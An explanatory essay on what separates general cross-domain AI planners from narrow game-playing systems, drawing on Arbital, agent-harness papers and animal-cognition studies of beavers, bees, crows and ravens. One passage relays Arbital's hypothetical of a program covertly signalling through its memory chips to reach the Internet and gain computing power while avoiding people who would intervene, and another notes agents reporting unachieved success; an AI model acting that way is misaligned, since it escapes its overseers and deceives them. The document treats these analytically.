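# The capabilities that separate general real-world agents from narrow game-playing systems

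## What it means to plan across domains

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and its success depends on the results. A chess program is a limited agent because its designers fixed both its possible actions (legal moves) and its goal (checkmate). Researchers call such a program narrow, however well it plays. A general agent can learn to solve kinds of problems it wasn't built for and combine the skills it learns. Systems vary in how general they are. The difference shows up in tasks that require more than one skill, including many ordinary errands.

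A tenant whose boiler breaks down in January wants hot water. That requires a new boiler, which a fitter has to install. First, the right boiler must have arrived, somebody must have agreed to pay for it, and somebody must be at home to open the door. The landlord will probably pay if the tenant can show that a repair would cost nearly as much as a replacement, so the tenant needs quotes. To get them, the tenant has to search suppliers' websites using the old boiler's model number, output and fault code. The chain of requirements ends there, because the tenant can read the fault code on the boiler's display right now.

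The tenant then carries out the plan in the opposite direction, and each step produces something the next one needs. Looking at the boiler (physical work) yields search terms, the search (computational work) yields quotes, and the quotes give the tenant an argument to put to the landlord (social work). No single step is hard, but knowing about boilers doesn't help the tenant deal with the landlord. The tenant needs both skills at once, since a persuasive letter about the wrong model would lead to a boiler they can't use. A plan like this, with steps in different domains that depend on one another, is a cross-domain plan.

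### Domains, policies and models

Much of the vocabulary for such plans comes from Arbital, a reference website on mathematics and AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Arbital's *Real-world domain* defines a domain as a class of problems that someone can aim a program at, with its own characteristic options. For example, the options in Go are the moves a player can make, and the options in driving are turning, accelerating and braking.

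How finely to divide a plan into domains is partly a matter of choice. By the definition in Arbital's *Cognitive domain*, a robot car works in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city, while its route-planning component works in the domain of finding efficient paths through a graph. The boiler plan therefore has no exact number of domains, and the number matters less than how far competence at one step carries over to the next. *General intelligence*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion forum that later took over Arbital's pages, gives an example at each extreme. Anyone who can drive a blue car can drive a red one, whereas superhuman Go turned out to need no general intelligence. Inspecting a boiler and winning over a landlord seem to have little in common, but the same page contains an argument that people underestimate such overlaps. An ancient Greek would have seen little similarity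 between captaining a ship and forging an anvil, yet both may use the same machinery in the brain for ordering tactics and correcting movements.

An agent also needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as a function $\pi$ that gives the probability of the agent taking each available action $a$ in each state $s$. Designers can write a policy by hand or have the system learn it. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It receives a reward signal, a number that measures how well things went, and shifts its policy towards whatever brought more reward.

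A system can do all of this without foreseeing anything. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* gives the example of a program that learns Pong, the early video game with paddles and a ball. The program doesn't need to represent what would happen if the paddle moved up. It may just repeat what won last time, which works as long as Pong stays the same. Tenants can't learn the boiler plan this way, because most go through it once, if ever, and they can't send the landlord a thousand bad letters to find out which wording works.

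The tenant instead has a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of research on robot manipulation, reports that the definition is unsettled. Some researchers want a world model to generate video, while others accept predictions in a compressed internal code, but they agree that it has to capture the consequences of actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines the term by this function alone, which makes it easier to compare systems that work very differently inside. Under this definition, a convincing video of a robot arm at work doesn't prove that the system that generated it has a world model, because the system may not have captured what the arm's movements do.

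An agent with a world model can choose actions by their consequences. It looks for an available action $X$ that gives the outcome it wants, $Y$, a high probability $P(Y \mid X)$. A chess program typically searches forwards, from the few dozen legal moves in a position through the replies and counter-replies to each. The tenant has no list of legal moves, and nearly all of the millions of things one could do in a cold flat have no bearing on hot water. An agent can avoid most of that search by backward chaining, in which it starts from the outcome, asks what would bring it about, and repeats the question until the answer is an action it can already take. Forward search also chooses actions by their consequences, so a system that uses it is still a planner.

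### The real world as a domain

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists abilities that might make an AI system powerful enough to need new safety methods. One is "cross-domain, real-world consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for their expected consequences, not the moral theory. To get a result Z, the agent works back to Y, which would cause Z, then to X, which would cause Y, then to W, which would cause X. The four lie in different domains, and understanding each takes different knowledge. In the boiler plan, Z is hot water, Y is the fitter's visit, X is the landlord's consent and W is a set of quotes.

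In Arbital's example, a program might realise that it could access its memory chips in a pattern that imitates a mobile phone signal, and so secretly get onto the Internet and gain computing power. To think of this, it would have to know about memory chips, phone signals, nearby phones, their connection to the Internet, the usefulness of more computers, and the other agents who would intervene if they noticed. Most of that knowledge would be no help in forming the plan without the rest. LessWrong gives a simpler example, in which a prank call at night would make a human Go player weaker the next day. A system that understood telephones but knew nothing about sleep could not think of this. Narrow systems, which Arbital compares to bees and beavers, lack both knowledge of the other domains and the means to connect them.

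"Real-world" here describes a domain where any means that works in reality is available. A realistic domain can be much narrower. A robot car has to compute its answers in real time from imperfect sensors, and it may meet a deer on the road or burst a tyre, but it still acts only by steering and changing speed. In an example on Arbital's page, the car's software starts running a hedge fund and uses the profits to hire a human driver. Only reality itself is a wide enough domain to include that option. Similarly, a chess game between people in a room has many more ways to win than a chess game on paper. A list on LessWrong includes annoying the opponent, bribing the referees and switching pieces while nobody is looking.

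An ordinary robot car lacks both the controls and the knowledge to act in the real-world domain, and Arbital's definition doesn't clearly separate the two. A car that can only steer, accelerate and brake can't advertise for a driver, even if it understands the labour market perfectly. With an Internet connection and a bank account, it would still have to work out that drivers exist and want wages. Designers can add the controls quickly, but the knowledge, and the ability to plan with it, are much harder to supply and also harder to measure.

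According to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote Arbital's articles in about 2015–2017, before capable language models existed. Arbital's page describes "current" AI systems as players of chess, Go and Atari games that can't learn about phones or Internet security, and current machine learning as nowhere near resisting an off-switch. Those remarks describe the AI of that period. LessWrong's copy of the page drops the word "current" from the passage on games but keeps the remark about the off-switch. The distinction between planning inside a domain and planning across domains doesn't depend on which systems existed in 2016, so it can still hold.

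### Language models in a loop

A large language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes it from a language-model agent with the example of investing, where a model can describe a strategy but only an agent can buy the shares. Similarly, if a tenant's boiler broke, a model alone could draft the letter to the landlord, while an agent could also send it and deal with the reply.

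A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes its central loop. The harness gives the model the current state of the task, checks the model's output for a tool request, runs the requested tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task counts as complete. The tools might edit a file, run a program or query a database.

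de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes four conditions and defends each by taking it away. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it can neither perceive nor change anything outside its own text. Without some management of the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once, old results pile up and bury the useful ones. And without at least one control that doesn't depend on the model's obedience, the agent can report a success that never happened and nothing will catch it. Many people use the word more loosely, for whatever software supplies a model's tools, memory and view of the task, and the looser sense is good enough for comparing agents. (Confusingly, "harness" is also a name for software that runs a benchmark and scores the results.)

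Harnesses make it harder to tell what a model can do on its own. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that developers now train frontier models with specific harnesses in the loop, so the harness is part of how the agent behaves. If an agent remembers the fitter's appointment three weeks later, it may be because the appointment was saved in a notes file.

### Seven questions

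There is no agreed test for any of this. Arbital's writers declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for an advanced agent because a system could become powerful in several ways. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition even of "agent" and organise their survey around five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a range, from agents specialised in one task to agents that shift between domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the familiar scale from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence, which is one reason to prefer several questions to a single score.

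These seven questions are a working list for comparing very different systems, not an established definition. They leave out autonomy, because a system could do everything on the list while a person approved each step. They also don't measure how well a system performs, since it could earn a yes on every question and still be mediocre in all seven areas.

1. Does the system learn domains that nobody built in? On the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* recommends asking how much something learns and not how much it knows. Transfer, the use of what a system learned on one task for a task it never trained on, is partial evidence. Language models make the question awkward, since nobody programmed boilers into them but their training text was full of boilers.

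2. Does it predict what actions lead to in those domains? Repeating an old success doesn't count, as with the Pong program. A formal result about agents that reach many goals bears on whether a capable agent could do without such predictions.

3. Does it chain backwards from a goal? From outside, a practised routine can look just like a plan. The two come apart when something changes, for instance when the usual supplier has closed.

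4. Does it pass results from one domain to another? The fault code has to reach the search box, and the price has to reach the letter.

5. Does it model other people or agents? The tenant needs some idea of what the landlord wants and fears, and of what he will do if nobody presses him.

6. Does it hold a plan over a long time and repair it? Suppose a plan has five steps and each works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole plan then works with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so an agent that can't recover from a failed step loses about two attempts in five.

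7. Does it get physical things done, itself or through others? The tenant never touches a gas pipe. Hiring a fitter counts, just as hiring a driver counts for the robot car.

The questions overlap, and a failure on one can be mistaken for a failure on another. A tenant who orders the wrong boiler may have misunderstood the fault, which is a failure of prediction, or may have understood it but miscopied the model number, which is a failure to carry a result from the diagnosis to the order form. Because the outcome is the same, telling the two apart requires a record of the intermediate steps, or an experiment that changes one step and leaves the others alone.

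## Beavers and bees as a comparison for narrow AI

Arbital compares narrow AI to bees and beavers. A bee is born able to build hives, and a beaver is born with an instinct for building dams. A person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with honeycomb inside it for strength. On this view, a chess program is like the beaver because it does one kind of work extremely well but can't use anything from another kind.

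The comparison contains three independent claims. The first is that beavers and bees inherit their building skills. The second is that they can't put those skills to new uses or combine them with other skills. The third is that humans can do both because they have a general ability to learn that the animals lack.

### Beavers raised without parents

A biologist can test whether an animal inherits a skill by raising the animal where it has nobody to learn from. Lars Wilsson, a Swedish biologist, began studying beavers in 1957, and he and his family lived with them from 1959. *My Beaver Colony* (Wilsson, 1968) describes the method. A keeper bottle-feeds the animal from a very young age so that it bonds with the keeper, who can then see which behaviour appears without teaching. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, a second-hand account, Wilsson put young beavers raised apart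 from their parents into running water, and they built dams using their parents' techniques.

Beavers seem to inherit their way of storing food too. Around 1920, two young beavers lived in a concrete tank outside a University of Minnesota building, and the naturalist Thomas Roberts watched them from his office window (University of Minnesota Libraries, *Beavers Revisited*, 2013). According to his description, held in the Minnesota Academy of Science archives, the beavers pushed edible branches underneath a raft of logs. As the logs slowly soaked up water and sank, their weight forced the food below the depth at which winter ice would trap it.

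A person who built this would be planning months ahead. The beavers had no adult in the tank to copy. Unless they had watched one before their capture, they were probably following an inherited routine that gets the same result, which an observer at the window couldn't have distinguished from planning.

### The sound of running water

A beaver that mends a leak could be trying to keep its pond deep, or it could be piling mud on whatever is making the noise. An ordinary leak can't show which, because it loses water and makes noise at the same time, so Wilsson tested the two separately. Gizmodo reports that his beavers built nothing in still or silent water, but when he played the sound of water running over rocks, they built on top of the loudspeaker. When he buried a speaker in a concrete wall, they stacked mud and sticks against the wall. He also ran a transparent, silent pipe through their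 burrows, so that they could see the water escaping, and played the sound somewhere else. The beavers covered the speaker and did not plug the pipe.

If that account is right, the beavers were following a rule rather than choosing actions for their effect on the water. The rule works in nature, where the noise comes from the leak, but fails when somebody makes the noise come from elsewhere. The Pong program that repeats whatever won last time has the same weakness.

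The story has become simpler as people have repeated it. Mental Floss's *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* credits the Gizmodo article but changes two details. In Gizmodo, the beavers burrow into the mud when the water is still, while in Mental Floss they bury themselves in it. Gizmodo also notes that what the beavers built over the speakers usually wasn't a dam, but Mental Floss calls it one. Britannica (2024) then presented the loudspeaker result as a fact of the day, without mentioning any doubts. All of these accounts describe one set of experiments, so the repetition adds no evidence.

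Later studies don't fit well with the idea that running water simply switches on building. Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, also separated the flow of water from its sound, using one young beaver in an experimental pond. The beaver avoided the sound. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, adds that it fled to another den and never built anything in response. A single animal can't overturn Wilsson's results, but this beaver should have built if the idea were right. It didn't respond systematically to changes in water level either, so its behavior doesn't support the view that beavers monitor the depth of their ponds.

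Żurowski studied beavers in the wild. He followed animals that conservationists had reintroduced to the Polish lakelands, visiting each site at least twice a year between 1974 and 1990. The beavers built 27 dams at 17 sites, and the water naturally made a distinct sound at only one of those sites. The Krutynia river had several beaver sites, plenty of willow and many noisy obstructions, but he never found beavers building a dam at those obstructions. The Krutynia is more than a metre deep. According to *Beaver*, a review of how beavers change rivers, they normally build dams where the water is less than about 0.7 metres deep, which is too shallow for them to move around safely. Depth therefore seems to predict dam locations better than noise does.

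Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and that they may use the sound of flowing water to detect a break in an existing dam. On that reading, Wilsson's beavers were making a repair in the wrong place. The argument has a gap because Żurowski judged the streams silent by human hearing, and a beaver may hear more. His records of where dams appeared also don't show what prompted beavers to build on a particular night.

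An inherited routine can evidently depend on many conditions. Wilsson's own theory, as Żurowski summarises it, was more complicated than the popular version. In it, season, pregnancy and the presence of young all affected building. Water rising into the nest prompted a beaver to build a lodge, building the lodge made it readier to build a dam, and sound made it readier still. Żurowski saw something similar when a beaver that had lived alone in shallow burrows for six years was joined by another. In May 1988 he recorded the voices of four kits, and that autumn the beavers built a lodge.

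One of Żurowski's observations looks much more like a plan. Beavers at two sites on a forest brook had used up the winter food near their ponds. They built another dam a few dozen metres downstream at each site, and the new pools gave them access to fresh trees. Near one of these extra dams, they cut branches and carried them upstream, through the main dam, to their winter store. Each step produced what the next one needed. But a beaver that builds a dam wherever it often feeds beside shallow water would do the same without thinking about the store. Distinguishing this habit from planning would take another experiment like the silent pipe, perhaps one in which researchers put fresh branches within easy reach and check whether the beavers still build.

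### The wasp that starts again

Philosophers and computer scientists have long used a digger wasp called *Sphex* as the standard example of a mindless routine. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she repeats this however many times the cricket is moved. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his writing on free will.

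The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre first reported the behaviour in 1879, after moving one wasp's cricket about forty times. In another colony he tested, the wasps gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and took the cricket straight in. Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the later studies and found that their results had always been mixed and that endless repetition isn't the standard outcome. Writers in the cognitive sciences repeatedly left this out, turning an observation about some wasps into a general claim about insects. People have that claim in mind when they call a program insect-like.

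### Flexibility inside a skill

Honeybees show how much variation an inherited skill can contain. In a natural nest, workers can't build perfect hexagons everywhere, because they make larger cells for drones than for workers, have to fit the comb into the cavity, and often have to join separately started combs that don't line up. Michael Smith, Nils Napp and Kirstin Petersen (2021), in *Imperfect comb construction reveals the architectural abilities of honeybees*, used automated image analysis to identify the irregular cells in natural combs. Workers joined mismatched combs using cells of intermediate size, recurring combinations of odd shapes (such as a five-sided cell beside a seven-sided one) and gradual changes in tilt. The researchers argue that the bees anticipate the awkward places, since a good join needs adjustments before the combs meet.

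A bee can anticipate in this way without a picture of the finished comb. In *What wasps can teach us about artificial intelligence* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe explains how wasps fit their nests into walls and under eaves without anyone directing the work. Each wasp follows simple rules and reacts to what the others have built so far, which biologists call stigmergy. Simple robots that follow a few such rules can build a wall together. A honeybee could produce a neat join in the same way, by adjusting each cell to the gap in front of her. She would still be far more adaptable than a machine that stamps out identical hexagons, but only in making comb.

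Some evidence suggests that beavers can also use their building skills for new purposes. Donald Griffin's *Animal Minds* reports that captive beavers piled material around a vertical pole to get at out-of-reach food on top of it. Beavers also cut pieces of wood to fit particular leaks, and in late winter some wild beavers cut holes in their own dams, which a beaver that only ever stopped leaks wouldn't do. The holes lower the water, which lets the beavers breathe while swimming under the ice. Griffin spent decades arguing that animals think consciously, and he selected striking cases, so these may be rare. The captive beavers may also have discovered by accident that they could reach the food this way, since beavers in captivity pile things up anyway. Even so, the pole case is evidence against a strict version of the claim that animals can't transfer their skills.

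### What learning adds

The clearest evidence that insects can learn something evolution didn't prepare them for comes from bumblebees. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only in two steps. She had to push one tab out of the way, without a reward, before she could push a second tab and uncover a sugar solution. Bees that had the box for up to 24 days without a demonstrator never opened it. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a sugary treat after the first step and gradually remove it. They then paired the demonstrators with untrained bees. According to a news report quoted in Martinez Beavers' *Cumulative learning from bees to beavers*, five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step.

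The five bees learned a task that wasn't built into them, since their ancestors never encountered boxes with tabs. But they needed a demonstrator, which in turn needed a human who already knew the solution, and the other ten of the 15 bees didn't learn the task. The experiment also doesn't show whether the successful bees understood that the first push made the second one possible or just copied a sequence of movements.

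The result matters for the third claim, that humans differ from other animals in having a general ability to learn. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans do calculus and build skyscrapers, and evolution can't have supplied a separate instinct for each. Something that helps with many different tasks must be involved, but it may not all be in the individual brain. Nobody invents a skyscraper alone, and the bumblebees show that even a small-brained animal can learn a behaviour from others that it doesn't discover for itself. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from language and thousands of years of stored discoveries. This is compatible with a general ability to learn, because stored discoveries only help an animal that can learn them, and understanding a book on dams takes much more general learning than copying another bee as it pushes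 a tab.

Other animals have some of this ability. Griffin describes a chimpanzee that finds a nut too hard for ordinary tools, walks 80 metres to where it left a piece of granite days before, and carries the stone back to crack the nut. Some crows use one tool to get another. The difference between these animals and humans is enormous, but it looks like a difference of degree.

### How far a game-playing program resembles a beaver

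The comparison correctly illustrates one important point, that great skill in one domain is no sign that an animal or a program can combine it with other skills. A Go program's strength doesn't help it make a phone call, and none of the beaver studies show a beaver combining building with a skill from a very different area, as the imagined dam with honeycomb would require.

The comparison is less accurate about where the skill comes from. Evolution shaped the beaver's instincts over a vast number of generations, while a program such as AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. In AI, the training procedure is the closest thing to evolution, and the resulting program is the closest thing to the beaver. A training procedure can be much more general than any one of its products. On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that Deep Blue, the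 chess computer of the 1990s, couldn't even play checkers, but a variant of the first algorithm to master Go later broke records in chess, and the same algorithm did well at Atari games. Each trained player might be as narrow as Deep Blue, but the method that produced them was more general, just as evolution produced both beavers and people.

Beavers also work in a much less predictable environment. A Go program handles countless new positions well, but its designers guarantee that the board and the rules stay the same. Żurowski's beavers had to deal with floods, droughts, and farmers and anglers who pulled their dams down. People left the dams alone at only seven of the 17 sites, and the beavers quite often rebuilt in the autumn. Of the seven questions for comparing agents, beavers therefore do well on physical tasks and on repairing their work over a long period, neither of which a Go program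 does outside its game. Beavers do badly, or nobody has shown that they do well, on learning new domains and on working backwards from a goal. There is little evidence on whether they model each other. Captive beavers work together when a lodge roof collapses, but each could be reacting only to the damage.

"Narrow" can describe an agent's world or the range of things it can learn to do. A Go program's world consists only of moves, whereas a beaver lives in the same world as everyone else but can learn to do only a narrow set of things there.

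### Are humans general?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat humans as the general case, as the discussion so far does. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that humans are specialists too. They say evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, and that people mistake this range of abilities for generality because they can't perceive what lies outside it. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. Because ordinary computers beat him easily, they conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that humans in general are bad at it.

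Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply seems right, if limited, because we can infer little about anyone's actual abilities from what a brain could do with unlimited memory.

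But Carlsen is a poor example for their purpose. His defeats show that humans don't perform very well at chess, but he was able to learn it even though evolution never prepared anyone for it, and people can also learn plumbing and tax law. Humans also often get round their limits by making things, and an account of human ability should include this because it is most of what separates them from beavers. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a falcon would drown in the sea and a whale couldn't fly, while humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale inside metal shells. Similarly, humans built the computers that beat Carlsen at chess.

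Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem rules out a program that is best at everything, but not one that does well across the problems people actually have, because those aren't a random sample of all possible problems and many share a structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. They recommend building separate specialists, such as one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry, and engineering the coordination between them where necessary.

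That coordination is the hard part of a cross-domain plan. Suppose a tenant had one excellent program for diagnosing boilers, another for finding prices and a third for writing letters. Something would still have to work out that the landlord cares about the cost of a repair, and get that cost from the second program. If engineers specify every such connection in advance, the system can carry out only the plans they foresaw. To go beyond those plans, the coordinator has to work out new connections itself, which is what people usually mean by general intelligence, even if it relies on specialist programs.

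A separate objection is that nobody can measure generality. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel ask the reader to imagine a list of every type of task, with a weight for each and a formula that turns a system's results into one score. Someone else could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. A system may be superhuman at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Humans have odd gaps too, and it would be unfair to judge their intelligence by a dolphin's standards, such as how well they cope in the sea.

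The choice of weights for different tasks hardly affects a comparison as lopsided as the one between a chess program and a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program scores 1 at chess and 0 at everything else, while the person scores 0.6 at chess and 0.8 at everything else. If chess has weight $w$ and all other tasks together have weight $1-w$, the program scores $w$ and the person scores $0.6w + 0.8(1-w)$. The program comes out ahead only if $w > 2/3$, which means that chess would have to count for more than two-thirds of all intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The weights matter much more when two systems are both fairly broad but have different gaps, as two language-model agents might.

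Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there is no mature formal theory of generality and that they can't say how to count environments or challenges, but they argue that generality still comes in degrees. They illustrate their test of how much something learns with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual drives, but Beth can get to places she has never been and could find a way round traffic. Goldfeder and colleagues start from an opposing view but reach a similar position, proposing to measure an AI by how fast it acquires new skills. They admit that they haven't defined which skills are important enough to count, so their measure still depends on how skills are weighted.

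## Crows and ravens that use tools in sequence

Watching an animal rarely shows whether it is planning, as with the Polish beavers and their extra dams. Crows and ravens are easier to test because they learn quickly in captivity and handle objects well, so an experimenter can control which parts of a problem a bird has met before.

### One stick to fetch another

New Caledonian crows make stick tools in the wild and use them to reach food. Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, tested whether these birds would use a tool to get another tool. They put meat in a horizontal hole 15 cm deep. An 18 cm stick that could reach it lay behind the bars of a box 1.75 metres away. A 5 cm stick in front of the box was too short for the hole but long enough to pull the other stick out. To eat, a crow had to turn away from the meat, use the short stick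 on another tool rather than on food, and carry the long stick to the hole.

Three of the seven crows did all this in the right order on their first trial. A fourth also got the meat on its first trial, after mistakenly taking the short stick to the hole once. The others first succeeded on their 5th, 19th and 23rd trials. Six of the seven began by using the short stick to reach for the long one, but some of the slower birds couldn't at first get the long stick out through the bars. In earlier studies of great apes, five of six gorillas and three of five orangutans used one tool to get another on their first trial.

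A crow that pokes sticks into everything would eventually solve the problem by chance. To check for this, the researchers put a second box, containing a stone, beside the first. All seven crows started by probing the box that contained the stick. Only one ever probed the other box, and she did so once, several trials after she had solved the problem.

In training, each crow had ten trials on each of three tasks: getting meat out of the hole with a long stick, pulling a long stick from the box when its end stuck out and then using it, and trying and failing to get meat with the short stick. So the crows had practised every part of the solution except using one stick on another. The team had never seen a crow do that in more than three years of watching them on the island of Maré.

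Taylor and colleagues then swapped the sticks, so that the long one lay free and the crows could use it to reach the meat directly. All six crows in this test first pushed the long stick into the box anyway, but they soon stopped, and none took the short stick to the hole. Taylor and colleagues read the quick correction as evidence that the crows understood what each stick was for. The initial mistake also shows how fast a solution can become a habit, since the crows probed the box needlessly after only about ten rewarded trials.

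The original success has a simpler explanation. The long stick had helped each crow get meat in twenty training trials, so by the time of the test the birds may have wanted the stick itself. A crow that reaches for things it wants with whatever tool is nearby would start correctly without considering the hole. Once it had the long stick, seeing the hole would prompt the next step. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven captive crows on tasks with up to three tools in a row, and they warn in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that several different mental processes could produce such a sequence.

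### Hiding the next step

If a crow only responds to what is in front of it, hiding the next step should make it fail. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues tested this in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019), using a wooden screen with separate compartments so that a crow could see only one stage of the problem at a time. The crow had a minute to look around all the compartments. Then the experimenter put the first tool in a separate small compartment, and the crow had to decide where to take it.

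The problems used two devices: a tube that a crow can empty only with a stick, and a platform that releases what is on it only when the crow drops a stone. In the stick version, the crow started with a stick, but the meat was on a platform, so it needed a stone. One tube held a stone and another held a second stick, which was useless. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone out of the tube, then drop the stone on the platform with the meat. The experimenter stopped the trial if the crow went to the wrong tube or took the stick directly to the meat. In the stone version, the crow started with a stone and needed a stick.

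A crow passed if it got 16 out of 20 trials right. Of the 14 crows, 11 eventually passed the stick version, all but one of them within 40 trials. Only four passed the stone version. A crow called Saturn did best on the stick version, with 20 out of 20.

These scores don't rule out habit, because the crows got meat for every correct trial and faced the same version over and over. A bird could have learned to take its stick to whichever tube had a stone in it. The second experiment made it much harder to succeed by habit. Eight crows faced stick trials, stone trials and a new "shortcut" trial in a mixed order. In the shortcut trial, the crow started with a stone and the meat was already on a platform, so it should go there at once and ignore the sticks in the other devices. A crow that always used its stone to fetch a stick would get this wrong. Four of the eight passed, after between 25 and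 69 trials, but Saturn was among those that failed.

In a third experiment, both devices held the same useful tool, but the crow could open only one of them with the tool it had. Three crows took part. In the stick version, they scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 straight away. In the stone version, none of them passed within 20 trials and only one did within 60. Habit alone could explain the stick scores, since the crows already had plenty of practice at taking sticks to tubes, but a habit of taking stones to platforms would have been enough to pass the stone version too. Neither habit nor a general ability to plan explains this pattern very well. Gruber and colleagues suggest that stones may be harder for the birds to handle or think about, since wild crows use sticks and not stones.

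Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead with tools. The shortcut trials are the best support for this claim. But over 25 or more rewarded trials, a crow could in principle have learned three separate rules, each linking its first tool and the meat's location to a destination. To use these rules, it would still have to remember what was behind the screen. The experiments therefore rule out the explanation that the crows responded only to what they could see. This is a weaker conclusion than planning, but it is an advance on the 2007 study.

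### Ravens that save a tool for later

The crows used their tools within seconds or minutes, whereas a tenant may have to keep a boiler quote for days until the landlord rings back. *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested whether ravens could prepare for something that would happen later and somewhere else. Earlier evidence that birds can do this came mostly from species that hide food for the winter, and critics had put it down to a specialised instinct. Ravens hide food too, but they don't habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so an inherited routine like the beavers' is unlikely to help them with either.

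Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each half of the study. In the tool half, they learned to open a box of food with a stone and learned that some other objects didn't work. The next day, each raven saw the baited box but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away, and an hour later, in a different place, they offered the raven a tray with the stone and three of the useless objects. They returned the box 15 minutes after the raven chose. In the barter half, the ravens learned over 35 trials to swap a token for food with a particular person. Someone else later offered them a tray containing the token, and the person who bartered arrived 15 minutes after that.

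Other tests lengthened the delay to 17 hours or added a small treat to the tray. The raven could have the treat at once if it gave up the stone or token. When the tray had a treat but no stone or token, the ravens took the treat every time. Lind (2018) points out in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that the ravens did the experiments in a different order from the published numbering. The table follows the actual order.

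| Test | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15-minute delay, treat on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Little or no delay, treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens didn't always use what they had chosen. In the first test, they exchanged about 78% of their tokens. On her ninth trial, one raven invented a way to open the box without the stone, so the experimenters left her out of the later tool tests.

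Kabadayi and Osvath rely most on two results. First, the ravens chose the right item in all eight of their first trials and used it in six. Three of the birds did both halves of the study, so they had already experienced the delay with the other item before they started the second half. But four of the five birds succeeded on their very first delayed trial, which a habit of saving can't explain. Second, the ravens passed up the treat more often when the better reward would come sooner. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay shouldn't have mattered if the ravens simply liked the stone.

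They conclude that ravens are "domain-general planners", because the birds did well with both tools and people. But no trial required a raven to combine the two skills in one plan, for instance by trading a token for the stone that opens the box. The bartering trials also show little about how ravens understand people. A raven needed to know only that this person gave food for tokens, which it could learn in the same way as it learned about the box.

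### A simpler explanation for the ravens

The ravens may have chosen the stone and the token only because those objects had brought them food and the others never had. Osvath had already conceded a similar point about apes in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), which he co-wrote. After so much training, an ape might pick the right item only because it had often led to a reward, and later hand it over out of habit.

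Lind turned this worry into a model. The animal in it stores two kinds of value. One, $v_{S\to B}$, is the value of doing $B$ in situation $S$. The other, $w_S$, is the value of being in situation $S$ at all. The second kind is how a click becomes rewarding to an animal that has often heard one just before getting food. When the animal does $B$ in situation $S$ and ends up in situation $S'$, both values change by the same rule:

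$$\Delta x = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - x), \qquad x = v_{S\to B} \ \text{or} \ w_S$$

Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of the result, which Lind set at 6 for the good food, and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. He set $\alpha$ at 0.2, so each value moves a fifth of the way towards what the animal has just experienced.

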